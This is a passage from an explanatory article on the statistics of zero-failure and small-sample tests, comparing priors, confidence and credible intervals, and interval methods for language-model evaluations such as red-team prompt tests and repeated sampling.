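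But the uniform prior is also an assumption. It gives a 50% probability that the new agent harms more than half of the patients, which no radiologist would believe. The result also depends on which quantity is given a uniform prior, an objection that R. A. Fisher raised in 1956, as Agresti recounts. Someone who knows nothing about p presumably also knows nothing about the chance that 100 patients in a row avoid a reaction, which is (1 − p)^100. Yet a uniform prior on p gives a 95.5% probability that this chance is below 1%. A uniform prior on that chance is equivalent to a Beta(1, 100) prior on p, and it would reduce the credible bound after 167 patients from 1.77% to 1.12%.

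Kerman also disputes that the uniform prior has little influence once some failures have occurred. After one failure in 40 trials, the uniform prior gives a 73% posterior probability that the true rate is above the observed 2.5%. The Jeffreys prior gives 57% and the Haldane prior 37%. Kerman proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which gives 51%, so the observed rate is almost exactly the posterior median. With no reactions in 167 patients, this prior gives a credible bound of 0.88%. But the observed rate is then zero, so the posterior cannot be centered on it, and Kerman concedes that the bounds are essentially arbitrary unless the prior carries real information.

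Some assessors like the uniform prior because it gives the highest bound of the common proper default priors, which seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues warn that a high estimate is not always the safe one, as they found in a case of newborn screening.

### For and against the Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys designed his 1946 rule to remove the dependence on scale. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data can distinguish p from nearby values. For a single trial, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and its square root gives Beta(0.5, 0.5). Kass and Wasserman explain in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that an assessor who applies the rule on another scale and then converts back gets the same prior. The Jeffreys prior therefore gives the same bound whether the assessor works with p or with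 (1 − p)^100. Its 95% credible intervals also have coverage close to 95% on average, which appeals to frequentists.

The rule makes the conclusion depend on the plan of the experiment as well as its results. If the researchers had planned to continue until they saw a fixed number of reactions, the Fisher information, and hence the prior, would be different even if the results were the same. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) reports that the statistician Seymour Geisser rejected the Jeffreys prior for this kind of reason and preferred the uniform one. He held to the likelihood principle, under which the data should affect a conclusion only through the likelihood.

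Jeffreys was not firmly committed to Beta(0.5, 0.5), the prior named after him. Kass and Wasserman note that he used a flat prior when testing hypotheses about a probability. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he also suggested reserving some prior probability for the extreme values, which here would include a risk of exactly zero. He came to see default priors as conventions, like units of measurement, that scientists could settle by international agreement. A convention makes results comparable, but it gives a radiologist no reason to believe that the risk is probably below 1.14%. Kass and Wasserman consider it dangerous to rely on any default prior when the sample is small.

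### For and against an informative prior

Winkler and colleagues think an assessor should use what is already known and say so openly. To check how much their result depends on the strength of the prior, they held its mean at 0.15% and varied the size of the imaginary sample from 1 to 5,000 patients. The credible bound changed substantially but never exceeded 0.4%, well below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

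This check doesn't test the assumption behind the mean of 0.15%, which is that the new agent resembles the old one. An assessor's judgements also don't always determine a single prior. Kerman finds that two different Beta distributions fit an almost identical pair of judgements, a mean of 0.143% and a 95th percentile five times as high. For the contrast agent, the second distribution is about Beta(0.224, 149), and it gives a credible bound of 0.35% after 167 patients instead of 0.11%. The bound thus depends partly on a feature of the prior that the assessor wasn't asked about. An assessor could separate the two priors by also stating a median. The second prior has a median of about one in 5,000. Beta(0.042, 27.96) has a median of about one in 700 million, and it is hard to see how a radiologist could justify so low a figure from one earlier agent with a risk of 0.15%.

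*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* proposes an easier task, in which the expert judges only whether certain borderline priors are plausible. A similar, simple calculation uses the Beta(1, b) priors of Jovanovic and Levy, which give a credible bound of about 3/(n + b). This bound falls to the old agent's 0.15% when b is about 1,829. Someone who wants to claim that the new agent is at least as safe can then ask whether existing knowledge is as strong as evidence from that many patients without a reaction.

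*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002) contains letters from Browne and Eddings about the contrast-agent paper and a reply from Winkler and colleagues. Browne proposed a more accurate rule, 3/(n + 1.7), for assessors who don't want to use a prior. Eddings objected to representing ignorance by a probability distribution and recommended intervals based only on the likelihood. Such an interval could contain every risk at which the likelihood is at least one twentieth of its maximum. With no failures, this means (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, so the interval ends exactly at the Clopper-Pearson bound. Winkler and colleagues agreed that researchers should report the likelihood, but argued that a small sample obliges them to think hard about the prior, and that most readers can't combine a prior with a likelihood in their heads. They asked researchers to commit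 to a prior and show how the conclusions change under reasonable alternatives. Eddings accepted that decisions require realistic priors, so the disagreement is mainly about what a scientific report should contain.

### Whether the interval includes zero

One choice of two-sided credible interval is the equal-tailed interval, which leaves 2.5% of the posterior on either side. With a uniform prior and no reactions in 167 patients, it runs from 0.015% to 2.17%. This excludes zero, although zero fits the data best. The lower end is above zero only because the method always cuts off 2.5% of the posterior on that side, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the agent causes some reactions.

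A highest-density interval contains the values where the posterior density is greatest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that, with a uniform prior and no failures, the density is highest at zero and falls steadily as p increases, so the interval starts at zero. For the contrast agent it runs from 0 to 1.77%, and its upper end is the one-sided credible bound. The Jeffreys posterior also falls steadily as p increases, so its highest-density interval also runs from zero to its one-sided bound. Highest-density intervals depend on the scale, and one calculated for the logarithm of p would exclude zero again. A one-sided bound avoids this problem because it marks the same failure rate on either scale.

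### A model tested 20 times

Suppose a company tested a language model on 200 tasks and recorded two failures, then retrained the model and saw no failures on 20 tasks. With a uniform prior and only the new trials, the 95% upper credible bound is 13.3%. If the company treats the old results as if they came from the new version, its prior is Beta(3, 199), which already has a bound of 3.1%. The 20 new trials update it to Beta(3, 219) and lower the bound only to 2.8%, so nearly all the assurance comes from tests of a different model.

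Kerman recommends giving earlier data less weight, to allow for differences between trials. If the company counts the old results at a tenth of their size, as 0.2 failures in 20 tasks, the posterior is Beta(1.2, 40.8) and the bound is 7.9%. The 20 new trials can't determine the right weight. Records of how much the failure rate changed between previous versions would help, if the company has kept them.

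Even a cautious weight can be wrong, because retraining may have improved the model on most tasks and made it worse on a few that the 200 old tasks did not include. The old results would also be a poor guide if the users' tasks, the harness or the scorer had changed.

Strong priors can also hide such a change when there is evidence of it in the new trials. If the new version had failed twice in 20 tasks, the full-weight prior would still give a bound of only 4.1%, less than half the observed rate of 10%. Gelman and colleagues recommend comparing the results a prior predicts with the actual results. This prior gives two or more failures a probability of about 4%, so that result should make the company doubt the prior. Having no failures would not raise this doubt, because the prior gives that result a probability of 75%. But a new version that fails on 10% of tasks would also complete 20 tasks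 without a failure 12% of the time, and the company would then report a bound of 2.8%.

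## The lost submarine: whether the 95% applies to the interval in hand

After 100 trials without a failure, the exact formula used for the 520 red-team prompts gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.95%. Many readers would conclude that the model's failure rate is 95% likely to be below 2.95%. Statisticians have argued about this inference since Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) quotes Arthur Bowley, who wondered in the discussion of Neyman's paper whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". Bowley said that after a test we know only that either the true value lies within the limits or something improbable has happened, and that weighing the two requires a prior. Here, either the failure rate is at most 2.95%, or a model with a higher rate has passed all 100 trials,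 which had a probability below 5%.

### Two bubbles and a 50% interval

Morey and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment that statisticians have used in various forms since 1939. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is in the middle, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to it. Two bubbles rise to the surface, each from a random point along the hull, so each is at most 5 metres from the hatch.

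One method uses the stretch between the bubbles as its interval for the hatch. Each bubble is equally likely to be on either side of the hatch, so half the time they are on opposite sides and the interval contains the hatch. This is true wherever the submarine is, so the interval is a 50% confidence interval.

Suppose the bubbles appear at 0.5 and 9.5 metres along a line on the surface. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both, so it lies between 4.5 and 5.5, and the 50% interval certainly contains it. If the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5 instead, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6, and the interval covers only half a metre of that range. For bubbles half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch about 5% of the time.

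The 50% is an average over pairs like these. A quarter of the time the bubbles are at least 5 metres apart, in which case the interval always contains the hatch. When they are closer together, it contains the hatch a third of the time. Before any bubbles appear, 50% is a reasonable degree of belief that the method will succeed. Afterwards it generally is not, because the rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are.

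Frequentists also judge a method by how often its intervals exclude false values. The best method here by that standard is a slight modification of the first method, which cuts the interval down to the places where the hatch could be when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 give the interval from 1 to 1.5, and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6. The hatch is probably outside the interval in the first case and certainly inside it in the second. Someone who received only the interval and its 50% confidence level could not tell which case had produced it.

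If the prior is uniform over locations, the posterior is uniform over the places where the hatch could be, and its middle half is a 50% credible interval. For bubbles at 1 and 1.5, this interval runs from about −1.1 to 3.6. Intervals built this way contain the hatch half the time, whatever the distance between the bubbles, so they are also 50% confidence intervals. But on average they exclude false locations less often than intervals from the modified method, so they rank lower in the usual frequentist comparison.

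The submarine is an artificial example, and Replication Index's *Statistics Wars and Submarines* (2018) treats it as propaganda in a war between schools of statistics that no new data could settle. But Morey and colleagues found similar behaviour in an interval that psychologists use to estimate the share of a measurement's variation that differences between groups explain. In one of their examples, three groups of ten people have very similar averages, and the 68% confidence interval for this share runs from 0 to 0.01. Thirty people are too few to determine the share that precisely. The interval is short because the averages happened to be closer together than they would usually be by chance. If they were slightly closer still, the interval would be empty.

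### Which models have no failures

The interval for a failure rate has no such obvious defect. After 100 trials without a failure, its upper bound is 2.95%, but any true rate below 100% is still possible. For any one model, the bound is either right or wrong. How often it is right among models that had no failures in their trials depends on which models people test.

Suppose some models fail on 0.1% of tasks and the rest fail on 5%. A model of the better kind has a 90.5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, and one of the worse kind has a 0.59% chance. If half of all tested models are of each kind, about 0.7% of the models with no failures are of the worse kind, and their failure rate exceeds the bound. If 99% of tested models are of the worse kind, that share rises to about 39%.

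The table shows what to expect if testers try 10,000 models, of which 9,900 are of the worse kind.

| Failures in 100 trials | 95% upper confidence bound | Better models | Worse models | Share above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 90 | 59 | 39% |
| 1 | 4.66% | 9 | 308 | 97% |
| 2 or more | 6.16% or higher | under 1 | 9,533 | 0% |

About 367 of the 10,000 bounds (3.7%) are too low, which is still within the 5% that a 95% method allows. Coverage also holds for each model separately, since the bound is above the true rate in every test of a better model and in 96.3% of tests of a worse one. But all the errors fall on models with zero or one failures, which are the models a company would most want to release.

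jnd18, in *The Rule of Three and Confidence Intervals*, describes trying to simulate the coverage of the rule of three and finding that this can't be done. The rule applies to only one outcome, so for a given model and number of trials it always gives the same bound, which is either always right or always wrong. Coverage is a property of the whole list of bounds, with one for each possible count.

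Reading the 95% as a probability for the interval in hand also leads to a contradiction. Neyman himself pointed this out in 1941 with a similar example. After 100 trials with no failures, the one-sided interval runs from 0 to 2.95% and the two-sided interval from 0 to 3.62%. If each had exactly a 95% probability of containing the rate, the rate would have zero probability of lying between 2.95% and 3.62%, which nobody has a reason to believe.

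### Neyman's argument about constants

In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) says that once a sample has given an interval from 1 to 2, the stated probability is obviously not the probability that the true value lies between 1 and 2. In his theory, probabilities other than 0 and 1 apply only to random variables, whose values can differ from one repetition of an experiment to the next. Although he does not know the thousandth decimal of π, it is a constant, and so is the average income of people who lived permanently in London in 1935. He accepts that a digit picked at random from the expansion of π has a probability of being a 9.

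Neyman instead offers coverage, which he says holds in the long run even if a statistician estimates a different quantity each time. He compares this to running a roulette bank. The banker knows how often the bank will win in the long run, however the gamblers bet, but can't tell how they have bet from where the ball has stopped. Morey and colleagues quote a 1941 paper in which Neyman says that the statistician decides to behave as if the true value were in the interval, and that this involves no belief about it.

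Neyman's argument depends on his definition of probability, as he acknowledges. He considers several theories of probability legitimate, just as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry are both legitimate, and calls the choice between them a matter of taste, influenced by convenience and the empirical facts. He says that a uniform prior is "perfectly justifiable" within Jeffreys's theory, though not within his own. His claim that a fixed failure rate has no probability is therefore true under his definition, but it does not show that people who use another definition are mistaken.

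The 39% in the table is also consistent with his theory. The failure rate of a model drawn at random from the 10,000 is a random variable, and in that case he regards Bayes' formula as a theoretically perfect solution. He thinks the formula is rarely usable, because the quantities statisticians estimate are seldom random variables and, when they are, their distribution is usually unknown. He would therefore accept that 39% of the models with no failures have failure rates above the bound, but he would not call 39% the probability that one named model does.

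### Probability as uncertainty

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, rejected the distinction between random variables and unknown constants. In a 1974 preface, discussed in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he writes that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something". We may be uncertain about the future, about a forgotten past, or about something we could work out but are unwilling or unable to, such as the thousandth decimal of π. The digit is 9, but someone who had not looked it up would have been sensible to bet one pound on 9 for a prize of 50 pounds. Saying that the probability is "0 or 1, but I don't know which" would not help them decide whether to bet.

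A harder problem for de Finetti was to explain what a prior for a failure rate is about, since he did not believe that objective probabilities exist. His answer, from de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, begins with the trials themselves. An assessor regards trials as exchangeable if, for any number of them, the probability of a sequence of results depends only on how many failures it contains and not on their order. If this holds however long the series gets, his theorem says that the probability of any particular sequence with x failures in n trials has the form

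∫ p^x (1 − p)^(n − x) dF(p),

where F is a probability distribution on rates from 0 to 1. This is the binomial model with a prior F. The assessor's opinions about observable trials imply the prior, and p stands for the share of failures in an endless series of trials.

Exchangeable trials need not be independent for the assessor. Suppose the assessor believes that a model is equally likely to be of the better or the worse kind. The probability that the first trial fails is 2.55%. If it does fail, the model is almost certainly of the worse kind, and the probability that the next trial fails rises to 4.9%. If instead the first 100 trials produce no failures, the probability that the next one fails is 0.13%. If the assessor knew p, earlier trials would not change this probability.

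In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes describes probabilities as logical inferences about individual cases. He called the error of treating one's own uncertainty as a physical property of the world the "mind projection fallacy". Unlike de Finetti, he held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. On this view, "the model has a 39% probability of exceeding the bound" is an inference from a clean run and the known mix of models.

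Jaynes also argued that confidence intervals work well only when they agree with Bayesian ones. In an example he published in 1976, three components fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours. Each works for the same guaranteed period, then fails after a further random time that averages one hour. The guaranteed period can't be longer than 12 hours, because one component failed then. Yet a 90% confidence interval based on the average failure time runs from about 12.15 to 13.83 hours, so every value in it is impossible. With a uniform prior, the shortest 90% credible interval runs from 11.23 to 12 hours.

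This example is weaker than it looks, because a frequentist can base the interval on the earliest failure instead of the average. The earliest failure contains all the information about the guaranteed period, so it is the better choice even by frequentist standards, and it gives a 90% confidence interval identical to the Bayesian one. The example does show that a method with the correct coverage rate can still produce an absurd interval.

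### What frequentists reply

*In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (Mayo, 1981) answers a complaint much like the one about the submarine. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had objected that the "best" confidence intervals are sometimes trivial because they are certain to contain the true value. Deborah Mayo, also a philosopher, thinks this kind of misunderstanding comes from wanting confidence intervals to measure probability, belief or support for a particular range of values, which they cannot legitimately do.

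Mayo's later work gives frequentists another way to assess claims from the data in hand. Mayo and Spanos (2006) base inference on severe tests. A claim has passed a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed with it less well had it been false. For 100 trials with no failures, the severity of the claim that the failure rate is below some value is the probability of at least one failure at that value. This is 99.4% for the claim that the rate is below 5%, 95% for 2.95%, 63% for 1% and 9.5% for 0.1%. Severity therefore shows how well the data test each of these claims, while a single bound covers only one. It also guards against what Mayo and Spanos call the fallacy of acceptance, accepting a value merely because the interval contains it.

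But severity does not depend on the mix of tested models. The claim that the rate is below 5% has a severity of 99.4% whether half of the models are of the worse kind or 99% are. This is reasonable for a measure of how well the test examined one claim. Severity would be a poor guide for someone who knows the mix and has to decide whether to believe the claim.

Another reply is that the 50% is wrong for the rescuers, but that frequentist methods can correct it. Ronald Fisher pointed out that a method's success rate can differ from its average within subsets of the possible results that one can recognise from the data. Statisticians call these relevant subsets. All pairs of bubbles half a metre apart form one, and within it the first method succeeds about 5% of the time, wherever the hatch is. Without using a prior, a frequentist can report this 5% or choose the interval that succeeds half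 the time whatever the distance between the bubbles.

This works for the submarine because the distance between the bubbles shows how informative they are without showing where the hatch is. The number of failures can't be split into one part that shows how informative the test is and another that shows what the failure rate is. Among tests with no failures, the 2.95% bound is always right if the model's true failure rate is at or below 2.95% and always wrong if it is higher. Conditioning on the result therefore tells the tester only that the bound is either right or wrong, unless the tester also has some information about which rates are likely.

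In a comment under Gelman (2017), *How to interpret confidence intervals?*, a reader suggests a weaker guarantee for the interval in hand, from work by the economists Müller and Norets. Suppose an opponent sees the data and may bet, at odds matching the confidence level, that the interval misses the true value. The interval is "bet-proof" if no betting strategy wins on average for every possible true value. The interval between the bubbles is not bet-proof, because an opponent who bets against it at even odds whenever the bubbles are less than 5 metres apart will win two thirds of the bets, wherever the submarine is.

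The upper confidence bound on a failure rate is bet-proof, which protects it against an opponent who knows only the test results. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate is below the bound is at least 95% for every possible count of failures (95.1% after 100 trials with no failures), so no betting strategy can win at every failure rate. But an opponent who also knew that 99% of the models were of the worse kind would make a large profit. At odds of 19 to 1, betting against the bound is profitable whenever the bound is wrong more than 5% of the time, and here it would be wrong in 39% of the tests with no failures.

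### Whether a prior has any basis

Even if a fixed failure rate can have a probability, one can still ask why a particular value should be trusted, since the value depends on the prior. From the same 100 trials, the probability that the rate exceeds 2.95% is 0.7% with the even mix of models, 39% with the bad mix and 4.9% with a uniform prior. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*, Fisher accepted Bayes' method only where observed frequencies supported the prior. Neyman similarly rejects a uniform prior chosen on intuitive grounds, because nothing guarantees that the resulting probabilities will match how often the statements are true.

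The objection is strong when an assessor has adopted a uniform prior only for convenience. The 4.9% then doesn't predict how many models with no failures will turn out to be bad. Gelman writes that a confidence interval has the usual Bayesian interpretation only with a flat prior. The discussion under the post gives an example where a flat prior makes no sense, an estimate that an early childhood programme raised adult earnings by 42%, with an interval from roughly 2% to 82%. Perezgonzalez (2017), in a comment on the paper by Morey and colleagues, suggests that the two kinds of interval may not differ in practice if everyone uses uninformative priors. For the contrast agent, that was nearly true with the uniform prior but not with the Jeffreys prior. Anyone who doubts the uniform prior therefore has the same reason to doubt a Bayesian reading of the confidence bound.

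Better evidence helps, but judgement is still needed. Rubin, in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, supports the Bayesian aim of fitting conclusions to the data at hand, but considers it essentially impossible in practice to make them accurate whatever process produced the data. A company could base its prior on the measured failure rates of earlier models. It would still have to decide whether to compare the new model with all models, with those from the same developer or only with its own previous versions, and the share of bad models might differ between these groups. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the nineteenth century.

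De Finetti complained in turn that frequentist procedures are artificial and cannot use everything that is known (quoted in Neyman, 1977). The second point is hard to deny for the 10,000 models. Someone who knows that 99% of them fail on 5% of tasks, but still assumes that every model with no observed failures has a failure rate below 2.95%, will be wrong about 39% of those models. Neyman's guarantee doesn't help, because it covers the statements about all 10,000 models, and this person acts only on the few with no failures.

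Nobody can calculate the 39% without such knowledge, but rougher knowledge may be enough. With failure rates of 0.1% and 5%, if no more than about 89% of the tested models are of the worse kind, at least 95% of the models with no failures have failure rates below the bound. An assessor may be able to defend that limit even without knowing the exact share. But the limit depends on the two rates. If the worse models failed on 3.5% of tasks instead of 5%, more of them would complete 100 trials without a failure, and the limit would drop to about 63%.

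## Twenty test questions: how the intervals perform in small evaluations of language models

Bowyer and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the accuracy of several models on a 20-question test from LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents. The model has to spell out strings of letters by calling tools in the right order, with a separate tool for each letter. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the textbook interval shrinks to a single point, as it does when none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output. For other models, the interval extended below 0% or above 100%. Both faults also appeared on a mathematics competition with 15 problems.

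Accuracy is one minus the failure rate, so an interval for one is the mirror image of an interval for the other. With 20 questions, the textbook interval for the failure rate extends below zero if the model fails one, two or three of them. After one failure, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. Cutting it off at zero would still leave the upper end too low.

Small tests are common because good questions are expensive to write and long tasks are expensive to run. Large benchmarks can also have categories with very few questions. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had around 300 questions when Bowyer and colleagues wrote about it, but some of its 23 categories had fewer than three.

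### Eighty thousand simulated tests

Bowyer and colleagues simulated their tests because they needed to know the true rate to measure how often each method's intervals contain it. They drew 100 true accuracy rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly the same coverage.

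At 100 questions, the textbook intervals with a nominal level of 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much the average varies between them. If all 20 observed results are successes, every new sample is also all successes, so this interval shrinks to a point too.

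Two methods, a Bayesian interval from a uniform prior and the Wilson confidence interval (published by Edwin Wilson in 1927), stayed close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes. The paper recommends either one over the Clopper-Pearson interval, on the grounds that the latter's coverage is above 95% at most true rates, which makes it wider than it needs to be.

### The Wilson interval

The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed failure rate p̂. Wilson's method instead calculates it separately for each candidate rate p, and keeps the candidates that lie within z standard errors of p̂. The ends of the interval are therefore the solutions of

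(p − p̂)² = z² p(1 − p)/n.

This is a quadratic equation in p, and solving it gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. With no failures, the interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²), so it doesn't collapse. Its centre is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is the failure rate one would get after adding about 1.9 imaginary failures and 1.9 imaginary successes to a two-sided calculation.

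The table compares the methods for 20 questions. The first three rows are confidence intervals and the last two are credible intervals. In the two-sided columns, the credible intervals leave 2.5% of the posterior on each side.

| Method | No failures, two-sided | No failures, one-sided upper bound | One failure, two-sided | One failure, one-sided upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 13.0% |
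| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 13.9% | 0.13% to 24.9% | 21.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 11.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Uniform prior | 0.12% to 16.1% | 13.3% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 20.7% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.002% to 11.7% | 9.0% | 0.5% to 21.1% | 18.0% |

All the intervals except the textbook ones would lead most readers to conclude that 20 questions can't rule out a failure rate of several percent. Choosing a one-sided or two-sided limit often changes the result more than choosing a different method. The Jeffreys prior is the exception when there are no failures, for the reasons given in the discussion of the contrast agent.

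### Why the Bayesian intervals had to pass

The simulation drew its true rates from a uniform distribution, and the Bayesian method used the same distribution as its prior. This guarantees that 95% credible intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, whatever the size of the test. Because the prior matches the way the rates were generated, the posterior after, say, two failures is the actual distribution of true rates among simulated tests of that size with two failures, so the interval contains 95% of them. The same holds for every other count. Apart from random error, the simulation could show a different average only if the code had a mistake.

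The results for the other methods are informative, but they are also averages over a uniform distribution of failure rates. Half of the simulated models have a failure rate above 50%, and only one in twenty has a rate below 5%. A company about to release a model would usually expect the model's failure rate to be below 5%.

Bowyer and colleagues checked what happens when the prior is wrong. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true accuracy rates from three narrower distributions, centred near 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small tests, which is safer than too narrow, and this excess width shrank as the tests grew. The results were much the same when they fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95% and simulated 3,000 datasets for each.

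These checks support the uniform prior for ordinary benchmarks, but they include no failure rate below 5%. The two-sided interval has a serious fault at very low rates. It starts at 0.12% after no failures in 20 questions, and higher after one or more failures, so its coverage is zero if the true failure rate is 0.1%. This hardly affects average coverage under the uniform prior, because only about one draw in 830 falls below 0.12%. A one-sided bound or a highest-density interval avoids the fault.

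### Coverage at one failure rate

A method's average coverage over many failure rates may differ from its coverage at a particular model's rate. A test of 20 questions has only 21 possible failure counts, so the coverage at any given rate is easy to calculate exactly. If a model's true failure rate is 5%, the two-sided textbook interval contains that rate only 63.9% of the time, mainly because the model has a 35.8% chance of no failures, in which case the interval contains only 0%. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals both have a coverage of 92.5%, and the Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals both have a coverage of 98.4%.

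The methods rank differently for one-sided upper bounds. If the true failure rate is at or below the bound for zero failures, no bound is too low and coverage is 100%. Just above that point, a test with no failures gives a bound that is too low, so coverage drops by the probability of such a test. With the Jeffreys prior, the drop comes at a failure rate of 9.0%. A model with a rate just above this has a 15% chance of no failures in 20 questions, so coverage falls to about 85%. With the uniform prior, coverage falls to about 94% at 13.3%. The one-sided Wilson bound falls to about 92% coverage at 11.9%, and Clopper-Pearson falls to exactly 95% at 13.9%.

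Even with 1,000 trials, the coverage of the Jeffreys bound still falls to about 85%, but at a failure rate of 0.19% instead of 9.0%. With the uniform prior, coverage stays very close to 95%.

A Bayesian need not see low coverage as a flaw, but it matters if a developer chooses the Jeffreys prior by default and readers mistake the result for a confidence bound. By the strict definition, Wilson's interval is not a 95% confidence interval either, since its coverage falls below 95% at some failure rates. That is acceptable for a typical benchmark score because the interval is narrower. For a safety claim after no failures in a test of 20, the Clopper-Pearson bound is only two percentage points higher than Wilson's, and it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every failure rate.

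Software for evaluating models now includes both frequentist and Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a tool whose developers chose a frequentist approach but acknowledge that one of the intervals they recommend is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. They think the choice between the two matters much less than the common failure to report any uncertainty.

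### Questions that come in groups

All these coverage figures assume independent trials. Reading tests often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In 2024, Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data of this kind. If s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, the squared standard error becomes

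SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. When questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation. If they are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

Accounting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. For an Anthropic model, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

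Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, so they are also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that intervals based on either ordinary or clustered standard errors had the wrong coverage when there was little data. If the model has no failures, every score equals the average, so every deviation from the average is zero and the clustered standard error is zero.

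### Fifty prompts, twenty runs each

Testers also create groups when they run the same prompt several times. Suppose they run each of 50 prompts 20 times and see no failures. If all 1,000 runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.30%. But if each prompt either always fails or never fails, the repeats add no information, so the testers have only 50 independent trials and the bound is 5.8%, about 19 times as high.

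Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Repeats reduce only the prediction noise, so each additional repeat helps less. In his example with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies clustered standard errors to repeated runs and cites Miller as saying that these can be more than three times the ordinary ones. That figure comes from different questions about the same passage, so testers cannot use it to estimate the correction for repeated runs.

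Some data suggest that failures often depend mostly on the prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran safety prompts three times each at temperature zero on four models. The worst model failed on 31.9% of its responses, but about two thirds of its prompts had no failure in three runs. That share would have been about 32% if the failures had been independent, and 68% if each prompt had either always failed or never failed. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the models usually passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten.

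Repeated runs can still reveal rare failures that a few runs miss. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran the same prompts up to 100 times each and found that some prompts that had looked safe after three runs occasionally failed, even at temperature zero. A user who sends such a prompt often enough will eventually see the failure. Broadwater models each response as an independent trial, but cautions that this assumption may make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

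### Hierarchical models

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Bayesian approach that estimates a separate failure rate for each prompt, and it gives simple formulas for credible intervals. Its advice to keep sampling until the intervals are narrow enough depends on how stopping rules affect them. The choice of prior matters a great deal in this approach because the prior enters the calculation once for every prompt. If a model ran 20 times on each of the 50 prompts and never failed in those 1,000 runs, a separate uniform prior for each prompt would give every prompt a posterior mean failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. The 95% credible interval for the average failure rate across the prompts would run from about 3.4% to 5.8%.

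A hierarchical model avoids this by treating the prompts' failure rates as draws from a shared distribution. The analyst places priors on the mean and spread of that distribution, and the results from all the prompts update both. Each prompt's estimate then moves towards the overall mean, especially if the prompt has little data, an effect called partial pooling.

Bowyer and colleagues use a simple version for grouped questions. Each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(dp, d(1 − p)) distribution, where p is the model's overall failure rate. The group rates are all close to p when d is large, and most are close to 0 or 1 when d is small. This was the only method in their comparison that had the right coverage at every test size. Part of this success was again guaranteed, because the simulation drew both p and d from the priors used in the analysis. Coverage stayed close to the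 target when they changed how the true rates were generated. But even in their checks with fixed rates, they drew d from its assumed prior, so these checks do not show how the method performs if that prior is wrong about how strongly failures cluster.

Luettgau and colleagues built their framework for more complicated data, with repeated runs of each task, tasks grouped by subject area, and several models evaluated on the same tests. They criticise Miller's methods for relying on large samples and say that hierarchical models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their examples use real results, whose true rates are unknown, so they can't measure coverage.

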